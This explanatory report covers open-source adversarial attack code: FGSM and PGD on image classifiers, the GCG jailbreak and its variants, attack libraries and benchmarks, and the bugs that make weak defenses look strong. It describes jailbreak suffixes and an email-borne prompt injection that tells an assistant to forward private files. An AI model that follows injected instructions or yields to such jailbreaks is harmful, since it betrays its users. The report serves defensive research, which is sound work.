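# How Open Attack Code Affects the Pace of Defense Research in Machine Learning

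## Attack code, defenses and the meaning of pace

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail and how developers can stop them. An attack is a method for making a model give an output its developer wants to prevent. A defense is a change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make attacks fail. Researchers who devise an attack often publish the code for it, which other people run, modify and build into larger collections. Specialists disagree about whether this growing stock of code speeds up work on defenses or mainly helps attackers, partly because "speed" can mean several things.

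Code has played an unusually large role in this field. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most of computer security, human ingenuity finds the best attacks and software only assists. With models that classify images, researchers found that simple programs that need little computation find mistakes far better than any person can, so people broke defenses by writing and running such programs.

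### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture x, which is a long list of pixel values, and assigns it a label. The model's behavior depends on its internal parameters, written θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model's output for x fits the correct label y. Training adjusts θ in small steps so that the loss goes down. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the picture so that the loss goes up. Formally, the attacker looks for a change δ that

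maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than the bound ε, which the attacker sets low enough that a person still sees the same picture. If the model gives x + δ a wrong label, x + δ is an adversarial example. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by a computer security researcher, shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a model labeled correctly with 88% confidence. The same model labeled a nearly identical copy "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

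Real attackers don't have to stay within such a bound. Someone disguising malware, for instance, can change as much of the file as they like as long as the program still runs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but defend the bound because it makes claims testable and because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

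To find δ, an attack program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

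Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its components is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by ε at the same time, in whichever direction raises the loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents the method in this targeted form and notes that the method's inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

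Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model to explain why such small shifts matter. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε · m · n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 150,000, the total rises by 10.5, although no single value has moved noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this model to share its weakness. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. People can still read the digits after a change of that size.

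Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is usually smaller than ε, and the program computes a fresh gradient at each new position xₜ, so it can follow a curve, whereas FGSM extrapolates in a straight line. Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. For example, with a bound of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, five steps in one direction would change a pixel by 10 levels, but projection limits the change to 8. Testers usually start from a random point inside the allowed range and run the procedure several times.

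In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final loss values for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns what such attacks find in practice and does not rule out rare, worse inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses.

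Most defenses for image classifiers take one of three approaches, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Developers train the model on attacked inputs (adversarial training), add a separate detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or process each input to remove the attacker's change before classification.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in data that the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. The injection works if the assistant follows that instruction.

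*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It uses slightly different terms, calling the email case "indirect" prompt injection and applying "prompt injection" alone to also cover users who override an application's instructions.

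Attacks on language models rarely have a limit comparable to the bound ε, since almost any text might cause a failure. Gradients are also a poorer guide for text, because an attacker cannot change a word or word fragment slightly, as one can a pixel. Nasr and colleagues describe the existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than skilled people working by trial and error. Researchers therefore publish and reuse collections of prompts that worked on earlier models, as well as programs that search for new prompts.

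### Measuring whether an attack works

For classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. One attack fools it on 300 of those 900, leaving a robust accuracy of 60%. A second attack fools it on 250 of the 900, including 100 that the first attack also changed successfully. Together the attacks defeat 450 images, which lowers robust accuracy to 45%, because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tried. A reported figure is therefore an upper limit, and the next attack may lower it. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their best network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks in their tests.

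Work on language models more often reports attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. If a tester submits 200 requests that a model should refuse and gets the forbidden content for 30, the rate is 15%. If the tester can try each request up to ten times and counts any success, the same attack might succeed on 120 requests, or 60%.

An attack's success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that use languages with little training data. The attacks' mean success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, a crude check that typically looks for stock phrases of refusal, but 2.7% under a stricter evaluator, a language model following detailed scoring instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue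 that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that aren't comparable. This makes it hard to measure progress from published numbers.

### What researchers release

Researchers can release an attack as a description in a paper, a script or part of a library. A description is the least convenient form. The FGSM formula fits on one line, but a reader has to write the program and obtain a model to run it on. A script already carries out the attack, but usually on the model and settings its authors used, so other users must adapt it. A library gathers many attacks behind a common interface. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents an early one, CleverHans, in which FGSM became a single function call with ε as an adjustable setting.

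Benchmarks add a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that different teams can compare results. Some, such as AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against language models that use tools, also include stored attacks. Ready-to-run tools are the easiest to use, because the user supplies a target and doesn't need to understand the attack. An "attack codebase" can be any published software that carries out attacks, even a single script.

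Whether researchers release code or only a paper affects who benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reason that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. An expert can rebuild code from a good paper, so the code matters more to less skilled attackers and defenders. Withholding the code may only delay wider use of a paper's idea, since the paper often prompts others to make it easier to use.

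In a static attack, the tester runs an existing attack, or a stored set of attack inputs, unchanged against a new defense. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies the defense and redesigns or re-optimizes the attack to defeat it.

### Three meanings of pace

One way to measure the pace of defense research is to count published defenses, and by that measure the field is busy. To build AutoAdvExBench, a test of whether AI systems can break defenses, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 research papers posted to the online server arXiv over ten years. They found 1,652 that might propose defenses against adversarial examples. They deliberately used a loose filter, so the true number is probably lower.

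Pace may instead mean how quickly researchers expose defenses that do not work. The same work counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In his talk, the security researcher said he could establish within two days whether a defense for image classifiers works, but he doubted anyone knew how to do this for language models.

Pace may also mean how fast real robustness rises, where real robustness is the resistance of the best available models to the strongest attacks anyone can mount. This is what users of a system care about, but it is the hardest to observe because every measurement depends on the attacks available at the time. The talk described progress on image classifiers as very limited after more than nine thousand papers.

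These quantities can move in different directions. A library that cuts testing from weeks to a day speeds up the exposure of flaws. It may also reduce the number of published defenses, if authors find the flaws first, while the robustness of the best model stays the same. A popular benchmark could instead lead to many new papers that all report good scores against the same stored attacks.

### Two opposed answers

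Supporters of open release argue that defenders must be able to study a weakness before they can fix it. A defense has to withstand every attack its designers set out to stop, and those designers are badly placed to find one that succeeds. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge authors to publish the code for their defenses and for any new attacks they write. They also invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Mądry and colleagues similarly posted their code and invited others to attack their networks, hoping to measure robustness more accurately and perhaps to find new attacks.

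Supporters of release made a similar case in the 2019 debate over publishing AI text generators. They said that malicious actors would build such systems anyway, that knowing about an attack helps people prepare for it, and that secrecy gives poor protection.

The opposing answer is that publication can entrench the attacker's advantage. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure helps defenders only where a fix exists, costs little and spreads easily. Software flaws often meet those conditions, so Shevlane and Dafoe see a reasonable case for disclosing them publicly, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. Misuse of AI often exploits something nobody can patch, such as people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and the published knowledge then continues to help attackers. Defenders may also gain less from publication, since they are often large companies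 that could have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They were writing about AI research in general, not attack code in particular.

ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers*, an opinion piece addressed to researchers, raises a narrower doubt about the benefit to defenders. It argues that developers who patch one jailbreak leave the underlying weakness in place, so they learn little from another paper showing that a small variation still works. Its objection is to wasted effort rather than to helping criminals. Some colleagues replied that even incremental attack work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough.

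## How attack code has been copied and extended

Whether released attack code helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on who reuses it and how. Two lineages of attacks, in which each attack reuses or modifies the code or method of earlier ones, are documented well enough to trace. One consists of classifier attacks, which researchers collected in increasingly large libraries from about 2016. The other centers on a jailbreak program from July 2023 that has inspired more than twenty variants and rivals.

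### Libraries of attacks on classifiers

AdversariaLib, a Python library from the University of Cagliari, was an early attempt to save researchers from having to write or adapt each attack themselves. In *AdversariaLib*, Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) described it as the first open-source library for testing machine learning systems against deliberate attacks. Their paper dates from November 2016, but its newest reference is from 2014, so the software may be much older.

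AdversariaLib contained a single attack, which its developers and other researchers had published in 2013. The attack follows a gradient to alter an input until the classifier mislabels it. In the paper's example, it changed a handwritten 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7, although the altered digit looked nothing like a 7. If an attacker couldn't inspect the target model, the library could train a substitute on the target's outputs and attack that instead. Corona and colleagues hoped that a community of users would add more attacks.

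CleverHans attracted a community of contributors. Its GitHub repository dates from 15 September 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The paper on version 1.0.0 had five authors. By June 2018, the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* had 26, and it covered 11 attacks that contributors had reimplemented from papers. The contributors included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped design a well-known attack, and Jonas Rauber, the lead author of a rival library. The report argues for shared implementations because a good score against a privately written attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is badly written.

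Several of those attacks use the signed gradient step of FGSM. The basic iterative method repeats the step much as PGD does, but without the random start. The momentum method also uses gradients from earlier steps, which keeps the search direction steadier. A programmer who already has FGSM needs only a few more lines of code for each of the others.

CleverHans soon became a tool for defenders too. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) told people working on defenses that testing with the library would assure them of robustness to the best known attacks. That was optimistic, because a library contains only attacks that someone has already written, in the form they wrote them.

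There were still few tools to choose from at that time. In July 2017, *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* listed five: CleverHans, AdversariaLib, textfool, ALFASVMLib and deep-pwning. Textfool deceived text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms, and ALFASVMLib attacked one type of classifier by flipping labels in its training data. Deep-pwning was subtitled "Metasploit for machine learning", after a popular collection of exploits for ordinary software.

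Foolbox appeared in the same month. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained in *Foolbox* that the code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to one framework, the software used to build models. Versions of the same attack also differed in many details. Foolbox worked with at least six frameworks and offered more than 15 attacks in a common format. Its developers also used it to publish their own attacks, including one that needs only the label a model chooses.

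Foolbox also changed what the attacks measured. It looked for the smallest change that fools a model, rather than testing whether a change of a given size does, and users could then compare models by the average size of that smallest change. No practical search is certain to find the true minimum, so a large figure may only mean that the attack missed a smaller change. Rauber and colleagues therefore advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them found.

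Companies also built libraries. IBM developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and the Chinese company Baidu developed AdvBox. AdvBox includes attacks on online machine learning services and on face recognition, along with a function for detecting deepfaked faces (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020, *Advbox*). In June 2020 IBM transferred ART to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. That same year, researchers released AutoAttack, which combines four attacks into one standard test.

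Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, surveyed 28 such tools. The figures below are theirs, taken from GitHub on 21 January 2026. A star is roughly a public bookmark, and a fork is a copy of a repository that its new owner can change independently.

| Library | First commit | Attacks | Defenses | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
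| CleverHans | 2016 | 18 | 1 | 6,402 | 1,400 |
| ART | 2017 | 74 | 37 | 5,784 | 1,283 |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 55 | 0 | 2,936 | 435 |
| AdverTorch | 2018 | 30 | 7 | 1,363 | 201 |
| AdvBox | 2018 | 12 | 5 | 1,409 | 268 |
| Torchattacks | 2019 | 34 | 0 | 2,135 | 367 |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 4 | 0 | 733 | 118 |

Star totals favor older projects, which have had longer to collect stars. CleverHans gained 972 stars in 2019 and 221 in 2025, while ART's yearly gain rose from 614 to 837, so interest has shifted to ART. Developers still update ART, but most of the other libraries now get few or no updates.

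Across all 28 tools, the survey's figures add up to 585 attacks and 116 defenses, and 15 of the tools include no defenses. Many of the 585 are versions of the same few attacks. Part of the imbalance also comes from the tools' purpose, since a tool for testing models needs only attacks. Still, someone who downloads one of these libraries to protect a model will usually find many attacks to test it with but few defenses.

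### Four ways code passes on

Forking is the most visible form of reuse. GitHub publicly links each fork to its original, so forks are easy to count but hard to interpret. Many people fork a repository only to keep a copy or to propose a correction. Ecosyste.ms lists one CleverHans fork that has no stars and that its owner had not changed for almost seven years, since about the time it was created. The fork count includes that copy but leaves out everyone who downloaded the files without forking. The count is also a poor measure of current use. CleverHans had 1,398 forks on 24 April 2025 and 1,400 nine months later.

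A second option is to import a library and call its functions from a new program. This leaves a line in the new program and often a citation, but no fork. For instance, *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018) used CleverHans, without needing to copy or change it, to fool networks that identify which camera model took a photograph.

Imports of attack code can be hard to spot from outside, especially when a company uses a library privately. Counterfit, an industry tool in the 2026 survey, offers 82 attacks, more than ART, but its repository records only 64 changes, compared with ART's 13,057. Most of Counterfit's attack code therefore probably comes from other libraries.

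Importing an attack from a library can also make it unclear which version the researchers ran. Rauber and colleagues warned that even routine updates to Foolbox could change test results. They asked users to report the version number and to compare models only when they were tested with the same version.

Developers may instead rewrite an attack from its published description, as the CleverHans contributors did. A rewrite leaves a citation but no fork, and the citation doesn't show how closely the new program follows the old one. For example, the CleverHans version of FGSM applies a change of a size, ε, that the user sets, while the 2017 Foolbox function of the same name searched for the smallest ε that fools the model. Both are fair readings of the same formula, but their results measure different things, and a paper that reports only "FGSM results" doesn't show which version was used. Citations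 also don't distinguish people who ran an attack from those who rewrote it or only mentioned it.

Finally, researchers can copy the test material without the attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) released a jailbreak program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) along with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing it. Later papers often used AdvBench without GCG. These papers usually cite the source, and their repositories may include a copy of the data file, but these may not reveal how much of the collection the researchers used. Zou and colleagues ran some experiments on the first 100 items and others on 388.

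Researchers also copy settings and scoring rules. Two months after GCG came out, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested defenses with GCG's default settings on different models. It also adopted a scoring rule that it attributes to Zou and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty stock phrases, such as apologies. This rule was easier to copy than the stricter standard in Zou and colleagues' own paper, which required the model to make a reasonable attempt at the task and noted that judging this might take a human.

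This last case is also evidence about pace, because it shows that defense researchers had the released attack code within two months. The only public record of it is a citation and a footnote with the repository's address, so anyone who judged GCG's influence by its forks could easily miss it.

### GCG's ancestors and descendants

GCG adds a string of text to the end of a request that a model would normally refuse, to get the model to comply. It builds the string by replacing tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that works best.

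Zou and colleagues credit the gradient-based shortlist to the 2017 method HotFlip and the 2020 program AutoPrompt, which searches for prompts that draw a desired output from a language model. At each step, AutoPrompt first chooses one position in the text and considers replacements only there. GCG keeps the shortlist but considers replacements at every position.

This small change had a large effect on the harder tests. Zou and colleagues gave GCG and AutoPrompt the same amount of computation per step and tried to make two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, output exact harmful sentences. GCG succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. In a second test, the model only had to go along with a harmful request, and the same added string was used for every request, none of which had been used to build it. Both methods reached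 98% on Vicuna, but on Llama 2, which was harder to attack, GCG reached 84% and AutoPrompt 35%.

Later researchers altered other parts of the search. A 2024 variant called MAC smooths the gradients over successive steps, as the momentum method does for images. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents T-GCG, which keeps the gradient scores but changes how the program chooses among candidates. GCG always takes the best candidate it has tried and can get stuck, so T-GCG chooses partly at random, with better odds for better candidates.

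Tan and colleagues found that, on a small Llama model, T-GCG succeeded on 73.6% of AdvBench requests under the stock-phrase rule, compared with 68.7% for plain GCG. When they had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were really harmful, the difference fell within the margin of error.

Most papers compare a new variant with its predecessors under conditions that the variant's own authors chose. *Claudini* (2026), mainly a study of whether AI agents can devise attacks, implements 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 and compares them more evenly by giving each the same computing budget. Its reference to GCG's "30+ descendants" is loose, since seven of the 33, including GCG itself, date from 2023 or earlier, and a few of the rest don't use gradients.

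The task was to make five open models output random sequences of tokens. The score is a loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Year | Main change to the search | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 2020 | Considers one position at a time | 9.24 |
| GCG | 2023 | Considers every position | 4.43 |
| MAC | 2024 | Smooths gradients over several steps | 3.85 |
| T-GCG | 2025 | Chooses partly at random | 9.95 |
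| TAO | 2026 | Scores candidates by their direction | 3.26 |
| GCG, tuned | 2023 | Same method, better settings | 3.26 |

Of the 26 methods from 2024 or later, only six achieved a lower average loss than plain GCG. A version of PGD for text, another idea from image attacks, practically tied with plain GCG at 4.44. The last row shows GCG, a 2023 method, after an automatic search for better settings that ran 100 trials on one model. This tuning improved GCG enough to match TAO and nearly match the best untuned method, which scored 3.23.

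To test the search alone, the researchers removed any parts that serve only to get around refusals, so a method that scored poorly in this comparison might still be a good jailbreak. TAO had some such parts. T-GCG had none, but a different budget or better settings might have improved its result.

On this test, at least, the number of published attacks grew much faster than their strength. This is mildly reassuring for defenders, because a team that carefully tunes the 2023 GCG code gets an attack about as strong as most later ones. It also means that when a new attack beats GCG run with its default settings, the improvement may come from tuning rather than a better idea.

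### Shared tests and collections of jailbreaks

AdvBench contains 500 harmful sentences that an attacker tries to make a model output word for word, and 500 harmful instructions that an attacker tries to make it follow. Zou and colleagues expected that the collection might need changes as developers changed what their models refuse, but other researchers went on using it. Tan and colleagues (2025) tested on AdvBench, as did Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Jailbreak Foundry* introduces a system in which AI agents turn jailbreak papers into working code.

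Two benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, were introduced in 2024 to make such tests more uniform. Fang and colleagues credit HarmBench with clearer assumptions about the attacker and clearer scoring. JailbreakBench put more weight on attacks that others can run and on fixed test conditions, so that researchers could track attacks and defenses over time. The people who built these benchmarks often built attacks too. Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, the first two authors of the GCG paper, also worked on HarmBench. Patrick Chao, the lead author of JailbreakBench, had earlier led PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and refines jailbreaks for another. Fork counts don't measure this movement of expertise between projects.

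EasyJailbreak (2024) and OpenRT (2026) are closer to the classifier libraries. They collect rival jailbreaks and make attacks, test sets and scoring methods interchangeable, so a user can run several attacks under the same conditions. According to Fang and colleagues, engineers still have to add each new attack by hand, often weeks or months after publication. A defender who relies on such a collection therefore tests against somewhat old attacks.

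General tools for attacking text models have also drawn a lot of interest. Owotogbe and colleagues counted 3,348 stars and 435 forks on 21 January 2026 for TextAttack, whose first commit dates from 2019. PromptBench, started in 2023, had 2,771 stars and 219 forks, and half of those stars came in its first year. Their survey leaves out code that only reproduces a single paper, including GCG's own repository. It therefore describes general-purpose tools, although a single paper's code can also have a large following, as GCG's has.

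Shared test sets influence which attacks researchers rebuild. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 jailbreaks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from the paper alone. They considered an attack, however strong, only if its paper reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, because they needed published figures to check their versions against.

New attacks can also reuse test material. REINFORCE-GCG, a 2025 descendant of GCG, favored changes in its search that HarmBench's automatic judge scored as successes. These scores give the attack a much better target than a list of stock phrases. But the search may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a fair test of such an attack needs a different judge.

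### How GCG has fared on newer models

GCG became well known largely because of its results on commercial models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built strings on open models and tried them on closed ones, which they could query but not inspect. They tried several strings on each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The attack succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5, 66.0% with Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% with GPT-4, but only 2.1% with Claude 2. Without an added string, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 had complied with 1.8%, 0% and 8.0% of the requests.

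Zou and colleagues considered it important to build an attack string on several requests and several models for it to work reliably, although strings built on Vicuna-7B alone nearly always carried over to larger Vicuna models. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, which describes GCG as one of the most popular automated jailbreaks, reports that even a string built on one model and one request carries over to others. If so, an attacker may need less preparation than Zou and colleagues suggested.

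Two years after GCG's release, Tan and colleagues ran it directly on three newer open models. With GPT-4o as judge, it succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The stock-phrase rule gave much higher figures for the two smaller models, 93.3% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama. Tan and colleagues knew the rule was unreliable but reported its results for continuity with earlier work. Against GPT-OSS-20B, GCG succeeded more often on requests for harmful computer code, at 12.3%.

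Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better. Their experiment can't establish this, because the three models come from different companies and differ in training as well as size. They also ran a considerably smaller search than Zou and colleagues did, to save computing time, and that alone may explain why the attack was less successful on larger models.

*Claudini* suggests caution about the 4.0% figure. In its tests, the GCG descendant I-GCG got harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a related model that screens messages for other systems, 47.5% of the time, though this was a different task in which the attack only had to make the model label a request as safe. In a separate test of prompt injection, the best of the tuned older methods succeeded 82% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained specifically to resist such attacks. Size alone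 evidently doesn't stop these attacks, and a low success rate for the original GCG code may reflect its weak search more than the model's resistance.

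## How long attack repositories last and what errors they pass on

Researchers keep publishing attack code, but defenders benefit from it only if it still runs and carries out its attacks correctly. Developers have stopped working on most of the well-known tools, and tests have found that popular implementations of some attacks perform much worse than they should.

### How many tools developers still maintain

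Owotogbe and colleagues began their survey with 11 tools from an earlier comparison. They drew 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code, ran each term through GitHub's searches and kept at most ten results per search. They checked the resulting 334 new candidates by hand and added the 17 that qualified, for a total of 28 tools. The survey leaves out one-off scripts, which may well not last as long.

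They counted a tool as active if someone had changed the main version of its code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Only five were active: ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and PromptBench's owner had archived it, which makes a repository read-only. The rule is fairly strict, since six of the inactive tools, including TextAttack, had received changes earlier in 2025. But the median inactive tool had received no changes in the previous two years, compared with 144 for the median active tool.

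Averaging the tools' lifespans would be misleading because the final lifespans of those still active are unknown. A survival estimate avoids this problem by counting each tool only at the ages at which researchers could observe it. Suppose ten tools reach the age of one year and one then becomes inactive, so survival is 90%. Another is still active but only 18 months old, so it drops out of the calculation without counting as a failure. If two of the remaining eight become inactive at two years, survival falls to 90% × 6/8, or 67.5%.

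Owotogbe and colleagues applied this method to the 27 unarchived tools. The median time before a tool became inactive was 40.63 months. They estimated that 92.44% of tools were still active after one year and 30.42% after five, but the five-year figure is imprecise because few tools were that old.

The paper also gives a second set of figures, with a median of 34.7 months and 85.7% of tools active after one year and 25.5% after five. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably measures the time to a tool's last change, while the higher one adds the 180 days without changes after which a tool counts as inactive. On either measure, development of about half of these tools stops within three and a half years.

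Public attention is concentrated on a few tools. The five most-starred tools have about two-thirds of all the stars, and CleverHans and ART together have nearly half of the forks. ART also accounts for about half of the closed pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in the survey's yearly counts. It is the only tool that is both very popular and active. CleverHans has 6,402 stars but is inactive, and the other four active tools have 413 stars between them.

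CleverHans has stayed popular although its maintenance has largely stopped, and a newcomer who chose a library by its stars would choose it. Contributors proposed 119 changes to it in 2019, 25 in 2021 and fewer than ten in each later year. Ecosyste.ms recorded no changes to the code over a full year in which the library gained 188 stars and 20 forks. Its introductory page still describes it as "under continual development", but the software versions it lists as tested, including Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, date from 2020 or earlier.

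### Whether inactive code is still useful

An inactive repository may be finished. The formula for FGSM has not changed since 2014, so a correct implementation needs no algorithmic changes. Unchanged code also makes results from different years easier to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues accept this point and stress that "inactive" does not mean unusable.

AutoAttack remains in use, although its developers last changed the code in 2023. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the "de facto standard" for measuring robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran it on a recent defense and got results consistent with those in the defense's own repository. CleverHans also still has users. Ecosyste.ms counted 1,707 downloads in a month and 134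 repositories that depend on it.

The software around an attack does change, however. Attack libraries rely on frameworks such as PyTorch, whose developers sometimes alter or remove functions, so a library that nobody updates can become difficult to run. Much of the maintenance Owotogbe and colleagues found was keeping up with such changes. A user of an inactive library may have to install old versions of the software it depends on, which is impractical if the model under test needs new ones.

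Mistakes in inactive code also go unfixed. Users notice when an attack crashes, but they may not notice when it searches badly, because it still runs normally and produces a believable number.

### How a faulty attack makes a weak defense look strong

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reported one such mistake in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). PGD changes a picture in many small steps. The libraries' versions always returned the picture from the last step, so they discarded a successful attack whenever the model mislabeled an earlier picture but labeled the last one correctly.

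Suppose a weakly defended model labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, and PGD finds changes that fool it on 80 of those 90. On 50 of the 80, later steps undo this, and the model labels the picture correctly again. A program that returns only the last picture reports 30 successes, so the model's robust accuracy appears to be 60%. With the same model and search, a program that keeps any successful picture reports 80 successes, and robust accuracy is 10%.

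This fault matters most when a defense makes the model's output change erratically with small changes to the picture, because an attack can then succeed at one step and fail at a later one. Pintor and colleagues retested one such defense, k-Winners-Take-All. In a repeat of its original test, its robust accuracy was 67%, but PGD had discarded a successful attack on 23% of the pictures. After they fixed this, smoothed the noisy gradients and ran more steps, robust accuracy fell to 9%. The discarded attacks could explain at most 23 points of that drop, so most of it must have come from the other two changes.

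They deliberately chose defenses that earlier researchers had already shown to be badly tested, so their results can't be used to estimate how often published figures are wrong. The results do show that a test can be unsound even if it uses a popular library, and that several libraries can share the same fault, so a tester who checked a Foolbox result against CleverHans could have got the same wrong answer from both.

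Rewriting attacks can introduce further errors. DEEPSEC, one of the 28 tools in the survey, contains its developers' own versions of 16 attacks and 13 defenses. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of the attacks and one defense and found a significant flaw in each. DEEPSEC's developers had reported that the FGSM attack succeeded 30.4% of the time on a model that classifies handwritten digits, but Carlini's version succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. Correct code for all five already existed in CleverHans, but the developers had not compared their versions with it.

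### Comparing versions of the same attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of attack code for image classifiers. It covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, collected from six libraries and the attacks' original authors. It tests them on five models trained on CIFAR-10, and a smaller selection on four trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each attack could use the model at most 2,000 times per picture, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. Nearly all ran with their default settings, as many users would run them.

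To score an attack, the researchers plotted the model's robust accuracy against the size of the change allowed. A strong attack pulls this curve down quickly and leaves little area beneath it. They also pooled the results, taking the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each picture, to estimate the best possible curve. The score is

(area if every attack fails − area under this attack's curve) / (area if every attack fails − area under the pooled curve),

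averaged over the models. If the three areas are 9, 4.5 and 3, for example, the score is 4.5/6, or 75%. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the pooled result on every picture. No attack managed this, which supports the practice of running several.

Versions of the same attack sometimes scored very differently. The table shows results for APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. The survey of 28 tools did not include the AdvLib library.

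| Pictures | How the test measured a change | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sum of all changes | Original, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change to any value | Original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet | Straight-line distance | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% |
| ImageNet | Largest change to any value | AdvLib, 97% | Original, 39.1% |

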